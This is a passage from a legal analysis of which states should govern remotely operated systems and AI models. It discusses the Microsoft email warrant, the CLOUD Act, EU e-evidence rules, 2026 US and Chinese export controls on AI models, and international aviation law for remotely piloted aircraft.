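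## The view that the state of the company in control should govern

Some lawyers and governments would let the state where a company has its headquarters govern the AI systems the company controls, wherever those systems run and whoever they affect. Their reason is that this state can summon the directors, search the offices and freeze the bank accounts. An island state that ships pass but seldom visit can do little to the company that supplies the ships' navigation software.

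### The argument from control

Files and computation move too easily for their location to be a good basis for jurisdiction. In a 2017 case in Philadelphia, Google explained that its network moved customers' data between data centres automatically, so an email could be in one country when a judge signed a warrant and in another when Google received it. If jurisdiction had depended on where the email was stored, the police could not have known which government to ask, whereas Google stayed in California with its managers and engineers.

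AI systems are just as mobile. A provider can answer one question from a customer in Rotterdam on a computer in Iowa and the next on a computer in Finland. If the model has a dangerous fault, a regulator will want it retrained or withdrawn from everyone. As long as the provider keeps the model on computers it controls, only the provider can do either. The home state can order the provider to do so, while a foreign regulator can often only block the service locally.

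The company's nationality also gives the home state a well-accepted ground for its claim. It is harder to say what a state may make a company do in another country. Cloud services are the best test case, because courts and legislatures have argued since 2013 over orders to hand over data kept abroad.

### The Microsoft warrant

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for the contents of an email account run by Microsoft. Microsoft gave prosecutors the records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It assigned accounts to data centres based on the country customers gave when they signed up, and it did not check their answers.

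The prosecutors could have asked Ireland for help under a treaty, but they relied on the warrant. The lower court ruled for them and held Microsoft in contempt, and the company appealed. Ireland told the appeal court that it would consider a treaty request quickly.

The two sides disagreed about whether the warrant enforced American law in Ireland. Under *Lotus*, American police may not search a data centre in Dublin without Ireland's consent, and Microsoft argued that making it fetch the emails amounted to the same thing. The government replied that a Microsoft employee could retrieve the emails from a keyboard in the United States, without anyone going to Ireland.

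On 14 July 2016, the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, ruled for Microsoft in *Microsoft v. United States*. The three judges applied a presumption that American statutes do not operate abroad unless Congress says so. The 1986 Stored Communications Act, which authorised the warrant, did not mention foreign data. The judges decided that the statute mainly protected users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where the emails were. Their order, quoted in the National Law Review, quashed the warrant as far as it covered "customer content stored outside the United States".

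One of the three judges, Lynch (2016), agreed with the result but thought the government's arguments were stronger than his colleagues had acknowledged. The prosecutors had already persuaded a judge that the account probably held evidence of a crime, as American law requires for a search within the United States. The emails were out of reach only because of where Microsoft had chosen to store them, and a criminal could get the same protection by giving a false country at sign-up. Lynch called on Congress to revise "a badly outdated statute".

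The government asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. In January 2017 the Second Circuit (2017) split evenly on the request, which left the ruling in place, and the dissenters published their objections. The Supreme Court heard argument in February 2018. Before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it. On 17 April, the Court declared the dispute moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) and set aside the 2016 judgment without deciding the legal question.

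The government had the better argument on international law. A state that orders a company on its own territory to produce documents is enforcing its law at home. American courts had long issued such orders to banks. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a fine of $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia for being slow to produce records from the Cayman Islands, whose secrecy laws protected them. But although no American official entered the Cayman Islands, the order required the bank to do something there that local law forbade.

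### Possession, custody or control

Under the CLOUD Act, a company that offers email, messaging or cloud storage must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Lawfare (2018), written before the Act passed, described this as writing the rule from the bank case into statute, and defended the rule as consistent with a state's long-accepted authority over matters with domestic effects.

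The CLOUD Act does not define "possession, custody or control", as Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) point out in *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody or Control*. The phrase is easy to apply when a company can open the file itself, but disputes arise when a different company in the same group has it. Some American courts ask whether the company that received the order has a legal right to obtain the data. Others ask whether it could get the data in practice, which is a broader test. LexBlog's *The CLOUD Act and the Warrant Canaries That Sometimes Live There* (2018) counts the Second Circuit, where Microsoft had won, among the courts that read the phrase most broadly.

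A company that receives an order has 14 days to object under a procedure in the Act. The judge may cancel or narrow the order only if three conditions hold:

- The customer is not an American citizen or resident.
- Disclosure would break the law of a "qualifying foreign government".
- The interests of justice favour the objection. The judge weighs, among other things, the American interest in the evidence, the foreign government's interest in secrecy, the penalties the company faces and whether prosecutors could get the data in another way.

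The second condition excludes most countries, because a government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Ireland had none in 2018, so Microsoft could not have used this procedure to rely on Irish law. When American law conflicts with the law of any other country, a company can still ask the judge to hold back out of respect for that country. This doctrine is called comity, and the Bank of Nova Scotia lost when it relied on it.

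### The agreements with Britain and Australia

The agreements exist mainly to solve the opposite problem. American law forbids American companies to give the contents of messages to foreign governments. A British detective investigating a murder in Leeds therefore had to ask the American government for the suspect's Gmail messages, and the answer could take most of a year, even if the suspect, victim and witnesses were all British.

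The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. British authorities can send an order straight to the American company, which may comply without breaking American law. The orders must concern serious crime, which means an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and American orders may not target people in Britain. Before an agreement takes effect, the American attorney general must certify that the other country protects privacy and civil liberties properly, and Congress can block the agreement.

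The US Justice Department told Congress that, in about two years under the British agreement, British authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests and American authorities had sent British companies 63. Its terms give the two governments equal rights, but most of the companies worth sending requests to are American. Such agreements limit the home state's power with its consent, and the home state chooses which states to make them with.

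### The EU's version

On the day the Supreme Court ended the Microsoft case, the European Commission proposed a similar power for European investigators. The EU (2023) adopted the e-Evidence Regulation five years later, and it has applied since 18 August 2026. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can send a production order directly to a company's office in another, and the company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Member states can fine a company up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for refusing.

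According to *The E-evidence Package*, an account of the talks, negotiators treated where data is stored as irrelevant from the start and worried about conflicts with the law of other countries, particularly the CLOUD Act. The regulation addresses these conflicts with a review procedure. A company that believes disclosure would break the law of a country outside the EU has ten days to send a reasoned objection, which can't rest solely on the data being stored there. If the authority that issued the order wants to keep it, a court in the same state must review it, and the company need not comply in the meantime. The court considers the interests the foreign law protects, how closely the crime and the people involved are connected with each country, and what would happen to the company if it complied. It may then uphold or lift the order.

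The two laws resemble each other more than the transatlantic argument about them suggests:

| | CLOUD Act | e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those within the jurisdiction of American courts | Those that offer services in the EU |
| Effect of storing the data abroad | None | None |
| Foreign laws that support an objection under the special procedure | Only those of governments with an agreement | Those of any country outside the EU |
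| Time to object | 14 days | 10 days |
| Who decides | An American judge | A judge in the state that issued the order |

The rows on coverage and on foreign laws matter most. The EU procedure is fairer to other countries, because a company can invoke Brazilian or Japanese law without showing that Brazil or Japan has an agreement with the EU. But the regulation is only partly an example of home-state jurisdiction. It applies to a Californian company because that company has European customers, which is closer to the effects view, although the company's control of the data is what makes the order workable. The EU also passed a directive that obliges such companies to name an office or a representative in a member state to receive the orders. Member states had until February 2026 to put it into national law (Newitt, 2026).

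### One account and two laws

In a further version of the invented collision, American prosecutors suspect that the software company hid a fault in its navigation software. They learn that the operator in Antwerp emailed friends complaints about the software from a private account, which an American company keeps on a server in Dublin. An American judge issues a warrant for the account.

The email company can open the account from its American offices, so the emails are within its control, and storing them in Dublin is no defence. The operator is Filipino and lives in Belgium, which meets the Act's condition about the customer for an objection. But the company cannot object under the Act's own procedure, because that also requires an agreement with the United States, and neither Belgium nor the Philippines has one.

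Under article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. The order must rest on an international agreement, or the company must have another ground for the transfer under the regulation. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2019 that companies would rarely have such a ground when served with a CLOUD Act warrant. If they are right, disclosing the data could bring a fine in Europe of up to 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, while refusing would put it in contempt of court in the United States.

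The company's last argument is comity. Its lawyers would say that the operator has no link with the United States, that Belgium can collect the emails itself and that a treaty exists for such requests. The prosecutors would answer that the suspected fraud took place in the United States and that Belgium would be slow. American judges have tended to side with prosecutors in criminal cases, and the judge can punish the company's managers, who live in the United States. The company would therefore probably hand over the emails and hope that no European regulator took an interest.

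The conflict is reversed if a Belgian prosecutor wants the private emails of one of the American software engineers, which are stored in Virginia. The prosecutor sends a production order to the email company's European office. American law forbids disclosure, so the company objects within ten days, and a Belgian court weighs the fisherman's death and the operator's work in Antwerp against the engineer's privacy under American law. The court might well uphold the order. The company would then have to break one country's law, and it would probably obey the United States again.

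Control determines which company must act, but it does not resolve a conflict between two states that both have power over that company. The home state tends to win because it has more power over the people who make the company's decisions. The operator, whose privacy was at stake, may never learn of the conflict.

### An American order to withdraw two models

A warrant applies to one account at a time, but in June 2026 the American government used its power over Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to cut off the company's two most advanced models worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence before any export of the models or any transfer to a foreign person anywhere in the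 world, including foreigners on its own staff.

Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, including Americans, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that a licence was no longer needed, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

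The EU can keep a model off the European market, and an operator's home state can discipline the operator, but only the United States could close the service in every country at once, which it did with one confidential letter. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented, because such letters usually restrict dealings with particular buyers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the letter was lawful under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on sending goods and technology abroad. The rules cover sending an item out of the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which controlled technology is released to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as sending it to that person's country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The essay concludes that calling this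 a release is a considerable stretch, since the department itself had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The government's best counter-argument is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On that theory, enough access amounts to a transfer of the technology. The essay's reply is that the older deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make compiled software a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model one.

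This reply is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for someone who has already sent a model millions of questions in order to copy it. But the letter did not distinguish between them. It also applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries.

### China's draft and the movement of technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the bans would also cover large models trained on sensitive national data (*China adds 40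 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and in the meantime exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

Under the ministry's explanation, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), the only test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers in another country meets the test, but letting that customer use the model through a website, app or programming interface does not, because the model stays where it was.

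Applied to the same four situations, the American letter and the Chinese draft give quite different results:

| Situation | American letter of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm in Rotterdam uses the model over the internet | Licence needed, though the legal basis is doubtful | No licence needed |
| The provider installs the model on the Rotterdam firm's computers | Licence needed | Licence needed if the technology is restricted |
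| The provider runs the model in its own data centre in the Netherlands | Licence needed | Automatic licence |
| A Dutch citizen uses the model while living in the provider's home country | Licence needed unless she is a permanent resident | No licence needed, since nothing leaves the country |

The Americans decided by who received the service. A Dutch student in Boston and a Dutch bank in Amsterdam lost access for the same reason, although neither possessed the model. The Chinese ministry decides mainly by where the technology goes, and uses control as a second test. A Chinese company that puts a model in its own data centre abroad gets a licence almost at once, because the ministry considers the risk there relatively controllable.

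The Chinese line is easier to apply, because a provider always knows whether it has shipped a model but often does not know a user's citizenship. It also leaves foreign customers better off. But China could reverse it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The ministry would not need anyone else's consent, because the companies are in China.

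Neither state can do much about a model whose weights the provider has already published. Anyone can download and run it, and the provider can no longer switch it off or know who has it. The Chinese draft reflects this limit by excluding technology that is already public from its controls. Home-state jurisdiction is therefore strongest over models whose weights companies keep private. For models that companies intend to publish, the home state has to act before publication to have any effect.

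### Users without a vote

The most serious objection to letting the home state govern is that it answers to its own citizens. The managers of an Amsterdam bank that had built its customer service on Fable 5 could not vote against the officials who cut off its access. In the Microsoft case, the emails were in Ireland and the argument was partly about European privacy, but the Irish government and Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German member of the European Parliament, could only file briefs as outsiders, as Littler records.

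The home state also won't necessarily use its power to protect foreigners. The presumption that protected Microsoft's emails in 2016 is that Congress normally legislates for conditions at home. A Dutch family seeking protection under American law from a faulty navigation system at sea may face the same presumption. The stated purpose of the June letter was American national security, not the safety of foreign users. A home state that collects taxes from a large AI company and relies on it to compete with another power has some of the same reasons to be lenient as Panama has with a shipowner.

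Supporters can reply that a Dutch bank that buys an American service has accepted some exposure to American law, because it chose its provider and could read the terms. This reply holds for the bank but not for the Dutch fisherman, who never chose the software on the ship that hit his boat.

Agreements between governments are a better reply. Britain's agreement with the United States binds American authorities to limits that protect people in Britain, so a foreign government can win a say for its residents. But Britain had to bargain for those limits, and it is an ally with a large police force and a similar legal system. Countries without these advantages have waited longer for an agreement.

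### Companies that can be taken apart

The argument from control assumes a single company based in one state. Large corporate groups have dozens of companies and can put the brand in one, the model in another and the servers in a third.

American courts do not require a company to be American to have jurisdiction over it. The Bank of Nova Scotia was Canadian, and its office in Florida was enough to give them jurisdiction. Global Data Review (2019) explains that the American subsidiary of a European technology company can receive a CLOUD Act order for data held by its European parent, if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of that data. Control in this sense can therefore give several states power over the same company, so the view loses the supposed simplicity of a single home state.

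A corporate group could use the same rule to avoid disclosing data. If its American subsidiary has no passwords, no legal right to the data and no staff who can ask for it, the subsidiary may have nothing to disclose when it receives an order. *The New US Cloud Act* argues, however, that an American subsidiary may have to obtain foreign data even if its own staff have no direct access to it. The extent of that duty depends on whether a court considers the subsidiary's legal right to the data or its practical ability to get it.

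Microsoft tried a split of this kind in Germany. From 2016 it sold a cloud service there in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled the data, and Microsoft's staff could access it only with the subsidiary's permission. This was a serious obstacle to an American warrant. But the service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and had fewer features, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018.

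The AI agent company Manus moved its registered headquarters from China to Singapore. According to an unsigned digest, Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), China's planning agency still claimed authority over the company because its core technology had been developed in China and it had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates. If the digest is accurate, the agency gave these ties to China more weight than the company's registered address.

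These cases suggest that a workable rule would determine control by who can retrieve the data, change the model or turn it off, regardless of corporate structure. Those people can usually be identified, but the rule may be hard to apply if they are a team spread over three countries.

### States that want their own clouds

Governments that do not want to be subject to another state's law have begun looking for their own providers. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data it held would never go to the American authorities without French consent. France's cybersecurity agency already had a certificate for cloud services handling sensitive data that limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. A few states have gone further and stored copies of their records in data centres abroad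 that a treaty places under their own law.

French officials who write such rules accept the main premise of the home-state view, that whoever owns the company will have final control over the data. That is why they want the owners to be European.

The June letter extended the worry from stored data to AI. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American export policy is moving towards a global licensing system, under which a country may need White House approval to build digital infrastructure or train its own frontier models. A Chinese academic has reasons to put this starkly, and Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days. But that is a long time for a hospital or port to go without a model it relies on, so those that use foreign models have to plan for losing access.

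Local ownership removes only part of a company's exposure to foreign law. A European cloud company with no American staff or assets faces little risk from an American warrant, but it still runs its AI models on chips that American companies design, and the United States controls the export of those chips.

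## The view that several states should share jurisdiction

Each of the views so far gives primary jurisdiction to one state, but in each case that state lacks something it needs to exercise it. Panama, for example, lacks access to the control room in Antwerp. Some lawyers conclude that no single connecting factor suits a system whose parts are in different countries, so each state should hold the duties it can perform best.

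Under a shared system, states agree in advance which of them certifies the machine, licenses the operator and investigates accidents, and each accepts the others' certificates. Six states already have claims over the invented collision, but their jurisdiction only overlaps, because no agreement divides these duties among them. Civil aviation has had a shared system since 1944. Since 26 November 2026 it has also had international standards for operating aircraft whose pilots sit on the ground, possibly in another country.

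### What the Chicago Convention gives to each state

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944, is the basic treaty of air law. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency for aviation. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Aircraft have no equivalent of a ship's right of innocent passage, and a scheduled airline needs permission from every country it crosses.

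An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it and cannot have two at once. Unlike UNCLOS, the Chicago Convention does not require a genuine link between the state and what it registers. The state of registry issues the certificate of airworthiness under article 31 and the pilot's licence under article 32. Article 33 obliges other states to recognise both documents if the conditions for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline does not have to prove at every border that its aircraft is airworthy.

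The state an aircraft flies over and the state where it is registered share the job of policing it. Under article 12 of the Chicago Convention, a state must make sure that every aircraft over its territory obeys its flight rules, and that aircraft on its own register obey the local rules wherever they are. It must also ensure that offenders are prosecuted. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules apply. If an accident causes death or serious injury, article 26 requires the state where it happened to hold the inquiry and allows the state of registry to send observers.

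Governments have not always performed these duties well. At its October 2026 meeting, ICAO's Legal Committee endorsed guidance and a web-based tool to help states enforce the flight rules under article 12. Both are non-binding (Thome 2026, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*).

### A veto over pilotless flight

Under article 8 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft without a pilot on board may not fly over a state's territory without "special authorization" from that state, and it must keep to the terms of that authorization. A 1929 amendment to an earlier treaty contained a similar rule. *Still going strong* (2019), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, suggests that the drafters of 1944 probably had missiles in mind. The wording still fits drones. Hansard (1997) records that when Lord Kennet asked the British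 government what limits applied to flying remote-controlled aircraft in other countries, the minister cited article 8.

A state can refuse to let a foreign drone fly over it merely because nobody is on board, a power that a coastal state lacks over ships passing through its territorial sea. People under the flight path therefore have a government that can refuse the flight before anything falls on them, which is what supporters of the effects view want.

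According to ICAO training slides (2025), the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft needs authorisation from the state of take-off and from each state on the route, and must normally apply at least seven days ahead. The application gives the number and location of the remote pilot stations, from which pilots control the aircraft, and explains how one station hands over control to another. A government can therefore learn where the pilot will be and refuse the flight if it distrusts that country's supervision.

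### Moving a duty to another state

Aircraft leasing strained the Chicago system long before drones did. An airline may fly an aircraft in Africa for years while its owner keeps it on the Irish register, and Irish inspectors may rarely see it. ICAO's Council urged states of registry to delegate any duties they could not perform well to the state of the operator, where the airline has its principal place of business. But delegation was only a practical convenience, and other governments could still hold the state of registry responsible.

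Article 83 bis, in force since 20 June 1997, made these transfers legally effective. When an operator leases, charters or borrows an aircraft, the two states can agree to transfer all or part of the state of registry's duties on flight rules, radio licences, airworthiness and crew licences. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it transferred. The transfer binds other states that have ratified the article once the two governments have registered and published the agreement or notified the states concerned directly.

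Under article 83 bis, a state that transfers the work also transfers responsibility for it. This solves a problem that remains open for ships, since Panama would still be responsible for the result if Belgium inspected the Antwerp centre on its behalf. But the duties can pass only to the state of the operator. A country that merely hosts the remote pilot station cannot take them over, even though only its inspectors can enter the station freely.

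### The standards that began to apply in November 2026

ICAO issues detailed standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention. They are firmer than the voluntary MASS Code because a state must follow them or notify ICAO of any differences. On 18 March 2024, the ICAO Council adopted a new Part IV of Annex 6, on international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* confirms that it applies from 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) reproduces the first edition of Part IV almost word for word. ICAO had amended Part IV once by May 2026, according to Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), so the current text may differ in places.

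Part IV covers only the "certified" category of drone, which needs the same kind of approval as an ordinary aircraft. Part IV does not yet support carrying people. Lighter and less risky drones cross borders under the national rules of each state involved.

Among the states with duties, the state of registry registers the drone, certifies it and approves its maintenance programme. Under the related airworthiness standards, the certificate covers the complete system, including the pilot's station and the radio link. The station has no nationality of its own. The operator only has to list the station's owner, maker and serial number in a manual.

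The state of the operator does most of the regulating. It issues the certificate the operator needs to fly internationally, limits the pilots' working hours and approves the operator's contract with any outside company that supplies the radio link. The operator loses its certificate if it does not give inspectors access to its facilities and records. Since November 2022 this state has also licensed the remote pilots, whereas the state of registry licenses ordinary pilots.

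The new division of licensing matches practice better, because the operator hires and trains the pilots, but it is harder to reconcile with the treaty. Article 32 still makes the state of registry responsible for licensing "the pilot of every aircraft", and an annex cannot amend a treaty. The standards are consistent with this only if a person on the ground is not a "pilot" under the article. On that reading, article 33 does not oblige other states to recognise the remote pilot's licence, since it covers only documents issued by the state of registry.

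Some operators will rent a station and its staff from a specialist company. The operator's state must supervise that company "in conjunction with" the company's own state, and both must find the service safe and secure. This international standard resembles the arrangement that maritime lawyers have proposed between flag states and host states. The operator must also make sure that local officials have access to a contractor's premises.

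The overflown state authorises the flight and must also have a programme for checking foreign operators. If it suspects a breach, it notifies the operator and, in serious cases, the state of the operator, and may have to consult that state about the operator's safety standards. It must recognise another state's operator certificate if the certificate was issued under requirements at least equal to ICAO's, but article 8 still lets it refuse the flight.

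Supervising remotely piloted aircraft is easier than supervising remotely operated ships because a remote pilot-in-command may control only one aircraft at a time, whereas the staff of a centre under the MASS Code may watch several ships for several flag states.

### Drones that cross borders inside the EU

The EU has its own division of duties for moderate-risk drones, which it places in the "specific" category. Flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as those inspecting a long power line, usually fall into this category or a higher one. Under the EU's drone regulation, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2025), an operator registers once, in the member state where it lives or has its principal place of business. That state examines the operator's risk assessment and authorises the operation.

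Suppose a Dutch company with such an authorisation wants to inspect a power line near Antwerp. Under article 13, it sends the Belgian authority a copy of the Dutch authorisation, the location, and any measures it has changed to suit the local airspace, terrain, population and climate. If the Belgian authority finds these measures good enough, it confirms this to the company and the Dutch authority, which records the measures in the authorisation. The company may then start.

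Each state judges what it knows best. The Netherlands examines the company's training and equipment, and Belgium does not repeat that work but considers local conditions, such as where the houses are near Antwerp. This is the clearest example of shared jurisdiction in use, but it relies on all member states applying the same regulation and on the European Commission's power to take a government to court for failing to do so. The rest of the world lacks both. ICAO can audit a state but cannot take it to court.

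### Offences committed on board, with nobody on board

Neither system settles who punishes a remote pilot. The main treaty on crime in the air is the Tokyo Convention, which governments signed on 14 September 1963. The Commonwealth's *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* describes the several years of study by ICAO's lawyers that preceded it. By 2013 the treaty had 185 parties, according to a report of ICAO's Legal Committee. It obliges the state of registry to establish jurisdiction over offences on its aircraft. For the purposes of extradition, it treats those offences as if they had also taken place in that state's territory.

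The convention's text covers acts by "a person on board". A remote pilot who is drunk at the controls in an office is not on board, so the convention does not require the state of registry to make that a crime. The commander's powers to restrain a dangerous passenger also have no use on an aircraft with no commander or passengers.

Governments have already amended the convention once because an aircraft's registration was a poor guide to which state should act. International Airport Review's *Governments must close legal loopholes on unruly passengers* reported airlines' complaint that leased aircraft are often registered in a different state from their operator's. ICAO's sub-committee on unruly passengers heard that only the state of registry had a duty to establish jurisdiction. A 2014 protocol, in force since 2020, extended jurisdiction to the state where the aircraft lands and, for some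 leased aircraft, the state of the operator, but still required the offence to take place on board.

The gap is narrower than it looks. The drafters in 1963 worried about crimes over the high seas that no state could try, but a remote pilot nearly always sits on some state's territory, and that state can prosecute under the ordinary territorial principle. Older treaties also cover deliberate attacks on aircraft. The law still doesn't require any particular state to prosecute or extradite a careless remote pilot.

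### A flight from Nairobi to Entebbe

Suppose a company with its principal place of business in Kenya leases a large cargo drone from an Irish owner, who keeps it on the Irish register. A contractor in Bengaluru, India, supplies the remote pilot station and an Indian pilot. The drone takes off from Nairobi for Entebbe in Uganda. Ireland and Kenya have no agreement under article 83 bis.

| Task | State | Weak point |
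|---|---|---|
| Certify the drone, station and link | Ireland | The station is in India |
| Certify the operator | Kenya | The pilot does not work in Kenya |
| License the pilot | Kenya | Article 32 gives this job to the state of registry |
| Supervise the station contractor | Kenya and India together | Neither has the final word |
| Authorise the flight | Kenya for take-off, Uganda for its own airspace | Uganda relies mostly on documents from elsewhere |
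| Investigate an accident | Uganda, with Irish and Kenyan representatives | Much of the evidence is in India |
| Prosecute | Uganda or India, and possibly Ireland or Kenya | No treaty says who goes first |

The drone loses its radio link over Uganda. It sends air traffic controllers the code for a lost link and follows its pre-programmed route. The pilot entered the wrong height for that route before take-off, so the drone hits a house and kills a woman.

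Uganda opens the inquiry. Its investigators have the wreckage, but the recordings of the pilot's inputs, the images she saw and her conversations are in Bengaluru. The standards require the station to keep recordings for at least 30 days, so Uganda has to contact the Indian authorities within weeks. To encourage crews to speak freely, the standards also restrict the use of audio and images from accident investigations in criminal cases, so Ugandan prosecutors may have to wait longer.

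Kenya can suspend the operator's certificate and the pilot's licence, and Ireland can ground the drone, without anyone's consent. Article 12 also obliges Ireland to ensure the prosecution of anyone who breaks the flight rules with an Irish aircraft, but Ireland has no practical way to reach a pilot in Bengaluru. If Ireland had used article 83 bis to transfer its duties to Kenya, Kenya would have the same difficulty.

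India can arrest and try the pilot because she made the mistake on its territory. Article 97 of UNCLOS may bar Belgium from trying the operator in Antwerp, but air law has no equivalent rule. Uganda may also prosecute because the woman died there, though it would need India to extradite the pilot.

The Überlingen collision is a precedent for holding a trial in the state where the controller worked. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The air traffic controller responsible for both planes was in Zurich, working for the Swiss company Skyguide. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007. The two countries had shared the work for years without settling who was responsible for it, and in the civil case a German court held Germany liable because it had never validly transferred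 control of that airspace to the Swiss company.

### Letting the best-placed state act

Aviation divides duties the same way for every flight, but Stępień and Rivera León suggest a looser arrangement for autonomous ships, which they call "dynamic or fluid" jurisdiction. Under a treaty, jurisdiction would depend on which state is best placed to enforce the law in practice, rather than on where the ship is registered or where the operator is located. Several states could have jurisdiction at the same time, or it could pass to whichever state suits the case. They describe this as enforcement based on convenience and accept that it would abandon long-standing principles.

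A dynamic rule is attractive because jurisdiction would move with the controls when one centre hands a ship over to another, whereas a fixed rule may give it to a state that no longer has anyone to question.

The idea needs more detail before any government could agree to it. Stępień and Rivera León do not say who would decide which state is best placed, or on what criteria. They point to Australian, Spanish and Polish laws that arguably allow jurisdiction even when the act has no single clear location. But these laws extend a state's own power, whereas a dynamic rule would also require a state to decline jurisdiction when another is better placed.

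In the Entebbe crash, no single state is "best placed" to act. India is best placed to seize the recordings, Uganda to examine the wreckage, Kenya to stop the company flying and Ireland to ground the aircraft. Applying the test task by task divides duties much as aviation already does. The dynamic version improves on that division mainly in emergencies and after handovers, when the state with the assigned duty cannot act in time. Even then, a state could act on another's territory only with the other state's consent, so the treaty would have to give that consent in advance.

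Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate, has a working model for prosecutions. It has published guidelines for cases that several member states could try. Under these guidelines, prosecutors consider where most of the crime took place, where the suspect and the evidence are, and what the victims need. The guidelines are not binding, but they give prosecutors a common list of factors to argue from.

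### Duties that fall between states

Critics of shared jurisdiction say that when four states are responsible, each can assume that another is doing the work. The new aviation standards have at least one gap of this kind. They define the state of the station provider as the one where the company has its primary place of business, wherever the station is. If the Indian contractor put its pilots in Sri Lanka, India would share the duty to supervise them, but only Sri Lankan inspectors could enter the building. The operator must arrange access for those inspectors, though nothing in Part IV requires Sri Lanka to send any.

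Another gap is over the high seas, where the permission for lighter drones to cross borders under national rules does not apply. ICAO's general rules assume things that small drones lack. Autonomy Global's *The Invisible Legal Wall Blocking Drone Operations Over the High Seas* (June 2026) lists pilots, physical documents and two-way voice communication among them. An operator that wants to inspect an offshore installation beyond the territorial sea may find that no state has clear authority to approve the flight.

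A third gap will grow with automation. Article 8 applies to fully automated aircraft as well as remotely piloted ones, so the overflown state keeps its veto. But Part IV is written for operations with a pilot to license, working hours to limit and a station to inspect. If software makes the decisions, several of the duties that states have divided among themselves no longer apply to anything.

ICAO knows that the work is unfinished. Its Legal Committee has had remotely piloted aircraft on its programme since its 36th session in 2015, according to ICAO's *Supporting Implementation Strategies*. The *Provisional Agenda* (2026) for the October meeting also listed cyber threats and other acts that existing air law may not cover. Thome reports that the committee found potential gaps and wanted more legal work on both subjects. The committee's proposals now go to the Council. ICAO is also still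 finalising rules on intercepting drones and fitting them into airports, according to Unmanned Airspace.

Gaps in shared jurisdiction are a good reason to name one state that must act when the others do not. In aviation, the obvious candidate is the state of the operator, because it already issues the certificate that the company needs to fly. States that share jurisdiction would then have a default, which the Swiss and German governments lacked in 2002.

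### Several permits and several trials

Operators worry, conversely, that every state sharing jurisdiction will exercise it. The Kenyan company needs approvals in at least two countries before starting each new route, and must also meet a third country's requirements for its station. ICAO's slides describe separate authorisation by each state as an initial stage, to be followed eventually by a full exchange of traffic rights. Until then, article 8 allows standing agreements between governments, so the operator need not apply for every flight.

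Contradictory duties are harder to remove than repeated ones. The standards require the station to record all audio, including the pilots' telephone calls, but a local privacy law may restrict such recording. The standards make some allowance for privacy, since cameras should avoid the pilots' heads and shoulders as far as practicable. Thome reports that participants in the October meeting also discussed the cost of conflicts between international requirements and data-protection laws, and thought ICAO guidance could help.

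Uganda could try the pilot even after India had convicted or acquitted her, because international law has no general rule against a second trial in another country. The EU has such a rule among its members. The 2014 protocol to the Tokyo Convention only requires states that learn of parallel proceedings to consult each other as appropriate, and it applies just to offences on board, so it would not help her. Any treaty on shared jurisdiction over remote operators should at least extend the duty to consult to cases against them, and preferably bar a second trial after a genuine first one.

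### When "best placed" means strongest

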